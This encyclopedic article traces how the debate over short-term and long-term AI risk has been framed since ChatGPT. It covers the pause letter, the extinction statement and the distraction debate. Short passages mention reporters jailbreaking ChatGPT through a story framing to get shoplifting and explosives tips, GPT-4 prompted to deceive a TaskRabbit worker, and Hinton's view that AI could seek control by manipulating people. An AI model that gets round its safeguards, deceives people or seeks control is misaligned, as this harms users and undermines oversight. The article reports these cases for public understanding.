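# Short-term and long-term AI risk in public debate since ChatGPT

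## What short-term and long-term AI risk mean

Public debate tends to sort the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) into two groups. Short-term risks are harms that people report now, or expect within a few years, from systems in use or close to it. The usual examples are discriminatory software, job loss and misinformation. Long-term risks are dangers that people expect from AI much more capable than today's, such as operators losing control of it, its owners permanently concentrating power in their own hands, or human extinction. Researchers call a risk existential if it could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its ability to shape its own future.

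The American company OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the division between short-term and long-term AI risk to a mass audience. Researchers had already been using the division, and arguing over it, for years. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) described one set of issues as immediate or imminent, such as privacy and biased algorithms, and another as longer-term and less certain, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. This definition combines two separate criteria, how soon an issue is expected to arise and how certain it is.

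### What the labels run together

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), the philosopher Carina Prunkl and the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone collected definitions from the literature and found that writers often used different scales for near-term and long-term issues. One guide to AI policy, for instance, defined near-term issues by time, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Under these definitions, a disaster next year from a suddenly much more capable system would be both a near-term and a long-term issue.

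They separated four dimensions:

- Capabilities: does the concern involve current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it involve immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future?
- Certainty: do researchers understand the problem fairly well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher care about impacts of every size, or mainly about very large ones?

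Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. "Long-term" could literally refer to either of the first two. Certainty and extremity are closer to the reasons people give for working on one problem rather than another.

Separating capabilities from impacts reveals problems that the two-way split hides. For example, present-day algorithms might entrench inequality in ways that later generations cannot undo, which would be a long-term impact of a short-term technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in roughly this area, which they thought the field had neglected. Scholars later distinguished decisive catastrophes, which are single events, from accumulative ones, which build up from smaller harms. Even the people best known for focusing on present harms did not always think of them as brief. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group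 that studies the social effects of AI, described bias issues as "long term and structural" in its *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) and warned against one-time technical fixes.

The four dimensions do not cover who gets hurt. Prunkl and Whittlestone treated that question as an underlying moral disagreement about whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people who will live later, and whether the worst off come first. Someone who puts the worst off first will probably study AI and inequality whatever they think about forecasting. The question seems important enough to ask separately.

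Mixing these things up has confused the debate. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, was no threat to humanity, and cited a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the argument for worrying had never depended on superintelligence arriving soon. As Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange, the real disagreement was over whether work on the problem today is important and likely to succeed, which the survey could not settle.

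The table below applies the five questions to four harms, as of 2026. The entries are rough judgements, and the evidence behind them follows.

| | Job loss | Biased hiring software | AI-assisted bioweapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual label | Short-term | Short-term | Either | Long-term |
| When does the harm come? | Early signs now, building over years | Now | Possibly soon; no agreed date | Disputed |
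| How sure is it? | Medium: experts divided on scale | High | Low: practical barriers may hold | Low: triggers poorly understood |
| How severe at worst? | High, mainly in lost livelihoods | Serious for each person, rarely fatal | Very high: mass death | Highest: extinction |
| How capable must the AI be? | Today's for some tasks, better for most jobs | Low: software of the 2010s will do | Today's may be enough | More than systems had in February 2026 |
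| Who is hurt? | Office and creative workers, newcomers early on | Groups already at a disadvantage | Potentially anyone | Everyone, including future generations |

Much of the evidence comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the risks of general-purpose AI published in February 2026. The review found that experts disagreed about the eventual scale of AI's effect on jobs, with early indications that total employment might hold up while demand for entry-level creative work fell, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. It also reported substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world danger of biological weapons, since such weapons are also hard to make for practical reasons, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The review judged that AI systems at the time lacked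 the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The severity row is the most surprising. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate the odds of catastrophe from 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise. Even assuming pragmatic countermeasures, the panel gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe in that period. The five included weapons and cyberattacks, a standard mass-casualty worry, and inequality and unemployment, a standard "short-term" one.

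A risk could count as catastrophic by causing either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Unemployment could qualify without killing anyone, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two thresholds may not be equivalent. So the result does not show that experts think mass unemployment is as bad as a pandemic weapon, but it does show that the label "short-term" is a poor guide to how large experts think a harm could get.

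A report can reverse the usual timing and treat job loss as a longer-term risk than misuse. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by a group with many Chinese companies and universities among its contributors, counted misuse and crime among the risks that already do damage, but described effects on employment and education as accumulating over the longer term.

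Of the four harms in the table, only biased hiring software fits its label on every question. Loss of control fits the "long-term" label on every question except timing, which is disputed. Job loss has the same label as biased hiring but differs from it on nearly everything else. AI-assisted bioweapons share the uncertainty of loss of control, but present systems might already be capable enough to help make them. Four hand-picked cases cannot measure a correlation, and Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that the dimensions are not independent, because anyone who looks for the very largest impacts has to tolerate some speculation. The dimensions do cluster, but the clusters are a poor guide to any particular harm.

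### Framing and agenda-setting

The labels have lasted anyway, partly because they are useful in arguments. Communication researchers call this framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard definition, in which to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. The aspects a frame omits are as important as those it includes.

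The best-known demonstration, which Entman retells, is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The safe option was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200 people, but by 22% when the same option was described as letting 400 people die.

The same event can be framed as a short-term or a long-term risk, though framing in the AI debate is usually less tidy than in this hypothetical example. Suppose a company releases a powerful model after hurried testing. A critic of present harms might say the firm is exposing users to biased or false output, and call for audits and liability. A critic worried about extinction might describe the release as another step in a race towards systems nobody can control, and call for a slowdown. Both descriptions could be accurate,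 but a reader who sees only the first will come away with a different idea of what the law should do than a reader who sees only the second.

Agenda-setting is a related idea that concerns which issues people think about and how high they rank them, a ranking that pollsters call salience. The classic study is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They then compared the answers with the emphasis in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that served the town, and found a correlation of 0.967. McCombs and Shaw said this did not prove that the media had set the voters' priorities. They were comparing averages for two groups over a fairly small number of issues, and a correlation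 does not establish the direction of influence.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, often called the distraction hypothesis, is true only if attention or money is limited and such talk shifts some of it from present harms to remote ones. Evidence that present harms are serious does not establish either condition.

### AI safety and AI ethics

The labels reflect two research communities. AI safety researchers focus on controlling advanced systems and preventing catastrophe, while AI ethics researchers focus on fairness, accountability and harm from systems already deployed.

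The worry that drives AI safety is nearly as old as AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned that a machine able to improve itself would far surpass human intelligence, and would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed docile enough to control. According to *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems after early predictions of human-level machines failed, and grew wary of talk about such machines. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom continued to raise the worry, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide readership. Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned parts of it into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from collecting its reward without doing the intended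 task.

AI ethics has different origins, drawing on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, among other fields. According to Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, it gained momentum as deployed systems caused visible, documented harm, and it gathered around conferences such as FAccT, which focuses on fairness, accountability and transparency. The two communities also tend to explain failure differently. A safety researcher often looks for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks for an old injustice that the system has absorbed and scaled up, and asks whose objective the system was pursuing.

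Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the distance between the safety and ethics camps. They sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by vocabulary and traced who wrote with whom. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between camps. But the camps also overlapped. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work that matched both the safety and the ethics word lists.

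Many critics of AI safety target longtermism, a philosophy associated with it that treats protecting the long-run future as a leading moral priority. As Baum explains the reasoning, if all human lives have equal value, then future lives count too, and there could be vastly more of them than there are people alive now. An action that improves humanity's long-run course can therefore matter more than almost anything that helps only people alive today, even if it has a small chance of working. AI comes into this argument only as one of several things that might change that course, along with nuclear war and climate change. Baum admits that the conclusion can seem harsh, since it means treating racial bias in criminal sentencing as less important than the risk from a speculative future machine. He also notes the irony that longtermism and concern about racial bias both rest on a principle of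 equality.

Concern about long-term AI risk depends less on longtermism than critics sometimes suggest. A person who expects AI to kill everyone within twenty years can object without a theory about future generations. But longtermism did shape the safety community, as did effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Bo and colleagues cite scholars who argue that these ties made the field ideologically uniform and shut out other voices.

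### The quarrel before ChatGPT

*Superintelligence* and public warnings from celebrities such as the entrepreneur Elon Musk set off the modern dispute. Many AI researchers reacted badly to the attention. One prominent researcher, Andrew Ng, compared the fear of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, objected on more political grounds in *The New York Times*, calling talk of superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum 2016).

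She developed the case in *Nature* that same month with the law professor Ryan Calo. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI, and came away thinking that researchers lacked an agreed method for assessing how AI systems affect people over time, even though hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using them. Meanwhile, hypothetical scenarios dominated the public debate, especially machines taking over the world and driverless cars having to choose whom to kill.

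Crawford and Calo gave examples of actual harm. The news organisation ProPublica had found that software judges used to predict reoffending was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. Another system predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications, and wrongly advised doctors to send people with asthma home. The hospital had always moved asthma patients straight into intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who needed further treatment. Finding that error requires knowing how the hospital works, because checking the code alone would not reveal it. They wanted funders to pay for this kind of research, which they called social-systems analysis.

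This is strong evidence that deployed systems were doing damage that few people were studying, but much weaker evidence that concern about superintelligence distracted people from that damage. Crawford and Calo did not show that any researchers, grants or news coverage had gone to superintelligence instead of courtroom software. The neglect they described could have had more ordinary causes, such as enthusiasm for the technology or a lack of money for social research.

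The first detailed reply in these exchanges came from inside the safety community. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) considered competition for money, talent and media attention separately. She saw little competition for money, since donors such as Musk gave because they cared about advanced AI and would not otherwise have paid for work on current systems. She also saw little competition for talent, because the safety field was tiny and attracted people with different motives. She largely agreed with the critics about media attention, writing that most coverage of advanced AI was alarmist and that she would be happy for journalists to cover current systems instead of superintelligence. Krakovna had a stake in the answer and offered no figures, but considering each resource separately made the claim of a trade-off easier to test.

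A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh went further in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* and called the divide itself a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about present policy, because research directions, rules and working relationships formed now could affect how later dangers turn out. People worried about the present could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. This argument about shared interests doesn't address what happens when both sides want the same grant or the same meeting with a minister.

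The distraction charge came up again in interviews that Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) conducted in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. They asked 25 scholars from computing, the social sciences, the humanities and other fields about the stories that dominate public talk of AI. The interviewees complained of two extremes, AI as a cure for everything and AI as a menace, and blamed the media, science fiction and large technology companies for both. Stories about superintelligence and existential risk, though important, might distract from pressing current issues. Almost all the interviewees thought superintelligence belonged to fiction.

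One scientist in the group, who fits neither camp, was irritated by predictions of both mass job loss and human doom. The scientist called both broadly untrue, arguing that no AI system could do anything like what most humans can do. This view also shows how much of the scepticism rested on what AI could do in 2020, which was about to change. As evidence for distraction, the study has the same gap as the earlier complaints. Chubb and colleagues recorded what specialists believed about public stories, but did not examine the stories themselves or what they displaced.

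## From ChatGPT to the extinction statement, November 2022 to June 2023

The first public worries about ChatGPT concerned wrong answers and student essays. OpenAI released the chatbot at the end of November 2022, and more than a million people had used it by 6 December, according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT banned on Q&A site over ‘substantially harmful’ answers* (2022). By then Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, had temporarily banned answers written with it. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quoted the moderators as saying that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but looked good and took almost no effort to produce.

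*The College Essay Is Dead* (Marche, 2022), published in *The Atlantic* that week, warned that nobody was prepared for what AI would do to academia. In *Is ChatGPT the end of trust?*, Kahn (2022) saw the Stack Overflow episode as a sign of a wider problem. He wrote that a convincing fraud used to take time and effort but took almost none with ChatGPT, so he expected an explosion of misinformation. He also reported illustrators' complaints that companies had trained AI on their work without consent and were profiting from it.

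New York City's public schools, the largest district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023. A spokesperson cited harm to learning and doubts about safety and accuracy, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. On 23 May, Klein (2023) reported in *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools* that the district had dropped the ban. A week later, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a warning about human extinction.

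One early worry was that ChatGPT would spread misinformation. NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2023) describes how analysts at the company, which tracks online misinformation, gave ChatGPT leading prompts based on 100 false stories already in circulation. ChatGPT produced false content for 80 of them, according to News Literacy Matters. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, predicted in The New York Times' *Disinformation Researchers Raise Alarms About A.I. Chatbots* (2023) that ChatGPT would be the most powerful tool for spreading misinformation the internet had ever seen. The test showed that the chatbot would usually write propaganda on request, but not that anyone would read or believe it, as Crovitz's prediction assumed.

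These early articles hardly mention extinction, but there are only a handful of them, and systematic counts of news stories are a better guide to the press as a whole. In December, Vice's reporters brought up superintelligence only to get around ChatGPT's filters. They asked for a story about a superintelligent AI with no moral constraints, and ChatGPT gave them tips on shoplifting and mixing explosives.

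### GPT-4 and the pause letter

OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. When NewsGuard's analysts repeated their test, GPT-4 produced false content for all 100 stories, more convincingly than before.

Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a halt in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March but became public about a week later, after someone broke the embargo on social media. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May the letter had 27,565.

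FLI asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. FLI also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

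The best-known passage consists of four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda? Should they automate all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? And should they risk losing control of civilisation? Propaganda and job losses are usually classed as short-term risks, and replacement and loss of control as long-term ones. The references also cover both kinds, but lean towards the long term. Of the 12 works that FLI cited for the claim of profound risk, roughly seven deal mainly with much more advanced AI. The rest include a study of how language models might affect the labour market and a survey of their ethical and social harms.

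Critics probably read the open letter as a long-term document mainly because of its remedy. A pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped models that did not exist yet and left ChatGPT and GPT-4 in use. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) confirms that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. It would not have helped a reader worried about propaganda from existing chatbots, though the watermarks and liability the letter also called for might have.

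The letter's wording also emphasized future risks. Even its question about work concerned the loss of all jobs, which nobody expected GPT-4 to cause. FLI did not mention bias or discrimination, or describe anyone AI had already harmed, but it did warn of "ever more powerful digital minds". The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, agreed that the companies were in an out-of-control race but denied that any of them had built a digital mind or was on the way to building one.

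FLI's reputation also mattered. Popular Science reported that many of the letter's backers were longtermists. The philosopher Émile Torres told the magazine that longtermists had promoted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks, as humanity's saviour, then became frightened when companies tried to build it. Readers who knew this could easily take the letter's points about propaganda and jobs as a preamble to its real subject.

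The list of signatories fits that reading less well. It includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI who told the US Senate in May that AGI might be 50 years away. It also includes Victoria Krakovna, an FLI co-founder who in 2018 had wanted journalists to write about current systems instead of superintelligence, and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had argued in 2019 that the divide between near-term and long-term concerns was a mistake.

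FLI's own argument was mostly about competition. FLI quoted an OpenAI statement that independent review before training new systems might become important "at some point", and replied that the point had come. It believed that company leaders would welcome a pause but feared falling behind, and that a joint public promise would relieve the pressure on all of them. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on limits for recombinant DNA experiments.

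FLI also had evidence from existing systems, but put it in the FAQ rather than in the letter. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could generate new biochemical weapons instead. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 described how people could prompt the model to trick a worker hired through TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. These examples would have made the letter harder to dismiss as science fiction.

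### Objections from opposite directions

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought FLI was asking for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he argued that the threshold that mattered was smarter-than-human AI, not the letter's "human-competitive" AI, and that a company might cross it without noticing. He wrote that nobody knew how to make such a system care about people, and that researchers could not learn from failed attempts, as scientists usually do, because a failure would kill everyone. He thought a solution could easily take 30 years, far longer than the letter's six-month pause.

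Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a falling cap on computing power and tracking of every specialised chip sold. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. After some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, he said on 31 March that he meant conventional strikes, which he would support even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

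The article does not fit the "long-term" label well. Yudkowsky quoted his partner's message about a little girl losing a tooth and wrote of the fear that she would not get the chance to grow up, rather than appealing to trillions of future people. The weakest step in his argument, which he mostly asserts, is from "nobody knows how to make an AI care about people" to near-certain death for everyone.

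The best-known criticism from the other side came on 31 March. First in FLI's list of references was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. The title refers to programs that string together likely words without understanding them. Its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not appreciate the citation. In a reply published by the DAIR Institute (2023), they accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype" and listed three harms already under way:

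- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a handful of firms.
- Synthetic media is spreading rapidly, which reproduces oppression and damages the supply of reliable information.
- Power is gathering in a few hands, which makes social inequality worse.

They blamed longtermism for the omission, calling it a dangerous ideology that focuses on hypothetical risks and ignores actual harm. They wrote that FLI generally shared a vision in which enhanced posthumans colonise space and create trillions of digital people.

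The reply also makes an argument about language that is sound whatever one thinks of longtermism. Describing a program as a mind encourages users to trust its output and shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. For the same reason, the reply rejects FLI's talk of giving society time to "adapt". It argues that companies have chosen to build ever larger models for profit, and that the public can do more than choose how fast those companies go.

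The four researchers agreed with the letter's call for watermarks and other ways of tracing synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, but did not want academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output.

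They mainly wanted regulation to require transparency. People should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model designs. They also wanted companies to be accountable for what their products generate, and the law to prevent exploitative labour practices.

Their claim that FLI had addressed none of the three harms is overstated. FLI's letter called for watermarks, which they acknowledged as a remedy for synthetic media, and it objected to a few technology leaders deciding for everyone. But they were right that it did not mention exploited workers or stolen data. The two sides' lists of regulations overlap more than their tone suggests. They disagreed mainly about whether more powerful future models should be the campaign's focus.

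In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Mitchell also complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI proposed measuring this by the amount of computation used to train a model, which most researchers considered a good proxy. Mitchell's broader complaint was about priorities. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

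Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom FLI had cited, told Reuters that she agreed with some of the letter but objected to its use of her work. She had argued in her paper that present-day AI, without reaching human-level intelligence, could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions about them. Her examples, like AI-assisted bioweapons, connect existing technology with the most extreme kind of harm.

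FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, answered that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously. In its FAQ, published the same day, FLI called discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and environmental harm deeply concerning, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and other measures against them. That support counts against the charge that FLI ignored present harms. But FLI published the FAQ in response to criticism, and far fewer people were likely to read it than the letter.

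### Hinton's departure and the Senate hearing

*'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reported on 1 May that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google. Hinton had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT. He had signed neither the pause letter nor a warning that 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence released several days later. Some readers concluded that he had left Google to attack it. He then wrote on Twitter that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly" (Hypebeast, *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, 2023).

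Metz wrote that AI could already spread misinformation, might soon threaten jobs, and could threaten humanity "somewhere down the line". Two days later, Hinton gave a talk that put the threat to humanity much closer. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, described him as seeing a "relatively imminent" existential threat.

Hinton had long thought computer models inferior to the brain, but the latest language models changed his mind. Although they had far fewer connections than a brain, they seemed to hold a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. Copies of a model could also share what any one of them learned with all the others at once, which people cannot do. Hinton expected that someone would eventually let such systems set their own subgoals. He thought a system would then discover that gaining more control helps with almost any other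 goal, and could get that control by manipulating people, even without a body.

Hinton had no solution. He said that stopping might be rational, but that competition between companies and between countries made it unlikely. His reputation and his decision to give up his job made the warning hard to dismiss as fantasy or salesmanship. His account of how models share knowledge also drew directly on his expertise, but his expectation that AI would seek control was more speculative.

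On 15 May, in *No need to wait for the future*, Mittelstadt and Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called warnings of AI catastrophe science fiction dressed up as science. Dwelling on imagined catastrophes, they wrote, "diverts attention from real ethical dangers". One of their examples was recruitment software that favours men for computing jobs because it has learned that most computer experts are men. Others were misinformation, for which they cited Stack Overflow's ban, and AI's use of water and energy. They offered no evidence that attention was being diverted, and their case also rested on their own forecast that AI was not on a path to surpassing human intelligence.

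The next day a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, along with Marcus and IBM's Christina Montgomery. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal began by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written and that software had voiced in a clone of his own voice.

Blumenthal then reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The senator suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, since mass unemployment was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman accepted the change of subject and talked about jobs. Marcus said that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. Altman then replied that he feared the industry could cause "significant harm to the world" in many possible ways,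 but he still did not mention extinction.

Although the pause letter had raised the risk of losing control of AI seven weeks earlier, the other senators mostly kept to near-term harms. Josh Hawley asked whether companies or foreign governments could use language models to manipulate voters. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling station, and it had directed voters to a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn asked who would pay the country singer Garth Brooks if AI imitated his songs. WorkLife (2023) summed up the senators' concerns as privacy, election manipulation, copyright and job losses.

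The witnesses' proposals did reflect the division. Altman suggested licences and safety tests for models above a certain level of capability, which would mainly apply to future systems. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses, with the strictest rules for those that could harm people most, and to make companies test the systems used in those cases for bias. She also opposed proposals by Altman and Marcus for a new AI agency, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*.

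### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed it. The signatories included Hinton, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Few people from the leading companies had signed the pause letter. Neither Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, nor anyone from Meta's leadership signed the statement.

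The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the text to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the exact danger, or about what to do, could still sign. A menu of 30 proposals "dilutes the message", he told Roose. He also told Meyer (2023), for *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that people might object to small details in a longer text. The pause letter had drawn such objections, including Altman's complaint that it lacked technical nuance about where to pause.

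Hendrycks also called the statement a "coming-out", saying that many people in the industry had voiced such fears only in private. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people were already discussing many urgent risks from AI but found it difficult to raise the most severe ones.

FLI had asked about propaganda and jobs, but the new statement was so brief that it mentioned only extinction. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gave the organisers' other views and called it crucial to address the harms people were already experiencing. Hendrycks argued there that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to build institutions for AI. He listed "disempowerment" with misuse and misinformation as an immediate risk, although most writers would call it long-term.

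Meyer asked Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner who had signed the statement, whether it might distract from global warming. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and still hoped that people might deal with one of these challenges in time.

Meyer himself was unimpressed. He thought the lack of detail had attracted the executives, since the statement made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything. The Los Angeles Times headline *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) continued with the question of whether it was all a marketing ploy. The executives did sign the statement that required nothing of them. This fits self-interest, but it also fits an honest belief that a six-month pause was a bad idea. Marketing is a poor explanation for why the academics signed, especially Hinton.

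Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, sorted worries about AI into "obvious" effects, such as misinformation and bias, and more hypothetical ones that sounded like science fiction. She asked why companies would release and keep improving a technology that frightened them so much. She also quoted Bender, who compared the signatories to villains in the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, pollution and bias.

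The most careful of the early replies to the extinction statement was *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan. They accepted that AI might one day wipe out humanity but denied that preventing this was a global priority, a term they reserved for problems that are both important and urgent. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably do any harm a rogue AI could do, and do it much earlier. They also argued that new rules against rogue AI might strengthen the companies whose leaders had signed the statement, even though the greatest danger from technology had usually come from the people who controlled it.

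They then gave the signatories a choice. If existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger was further off and depended on an unpredictable breakthrough, as they thought most signatories believed, inequality and threats to freedom should come first. Yudkowsky had already called for a shutdown. Most signatories could reject the choice, because a distant or uncertain danger may still need years of preparation, as Hendrycks argued about pandemics. The argument about rogue humans is also a weaker objection to the statement than it seems, because Hendrycks named AI-made bioweapons as one route to disaster when he explained the statement to reporters, according to Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*.

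Lazar and colleagues made a stronger point when they asked why anyone should trust governments and companies to handle future AI if they would not address the harms people already faced. They wanted institutions that could reduce existing risks and adapt to new ones. They also wanted someone to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building such powerful systems at all. They thought extreme risks could be part of that conversation but should not dominate it. In late June the journal *Nature* went further and published an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday.

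## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

*Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price quotes the editors as dismissing "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk and comparing them to a magician's sleight of hand because they draw attention away from the real issues.

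Other critics had said much the same earlier that month. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google AI researcher who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, spoke in Berlin on 5 June. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reported that she saw an attempt to turn the world's attention from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance to threats that might never arrive. Whittaker also complained that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said that a "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from tractable problems they could start on at once. In October Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative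 attention".

These complaints combine at least three claims:

- Attention and money are limited, so whatever goes to extinction is lost to present harms.
- Talk of extinction helps AI companies, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them.
- Talk of extinction lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

The claim that talk of extinction enriches AI companies and the claim that it draws attention away from biased software need different evidence, because either could be true without the other.

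### Limited attention

Most critics who said that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms did not explain how. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, tried to. It starts from limits on what institutions can do. A government passes only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every danger at once, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society tends to focus on the same things. If famous scientists warn that AI might kill everyone, the essay argues, regulators and researchers will focus on that risk too.

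Their other mechanism is the content of the rules. Limits on openly releasing AI models make sense if the aim is to stop a rogue system from spreading, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Requiring researchers to fill in questionnaires about existential risk might leave them less time to ask whether their models reinforce social biases.

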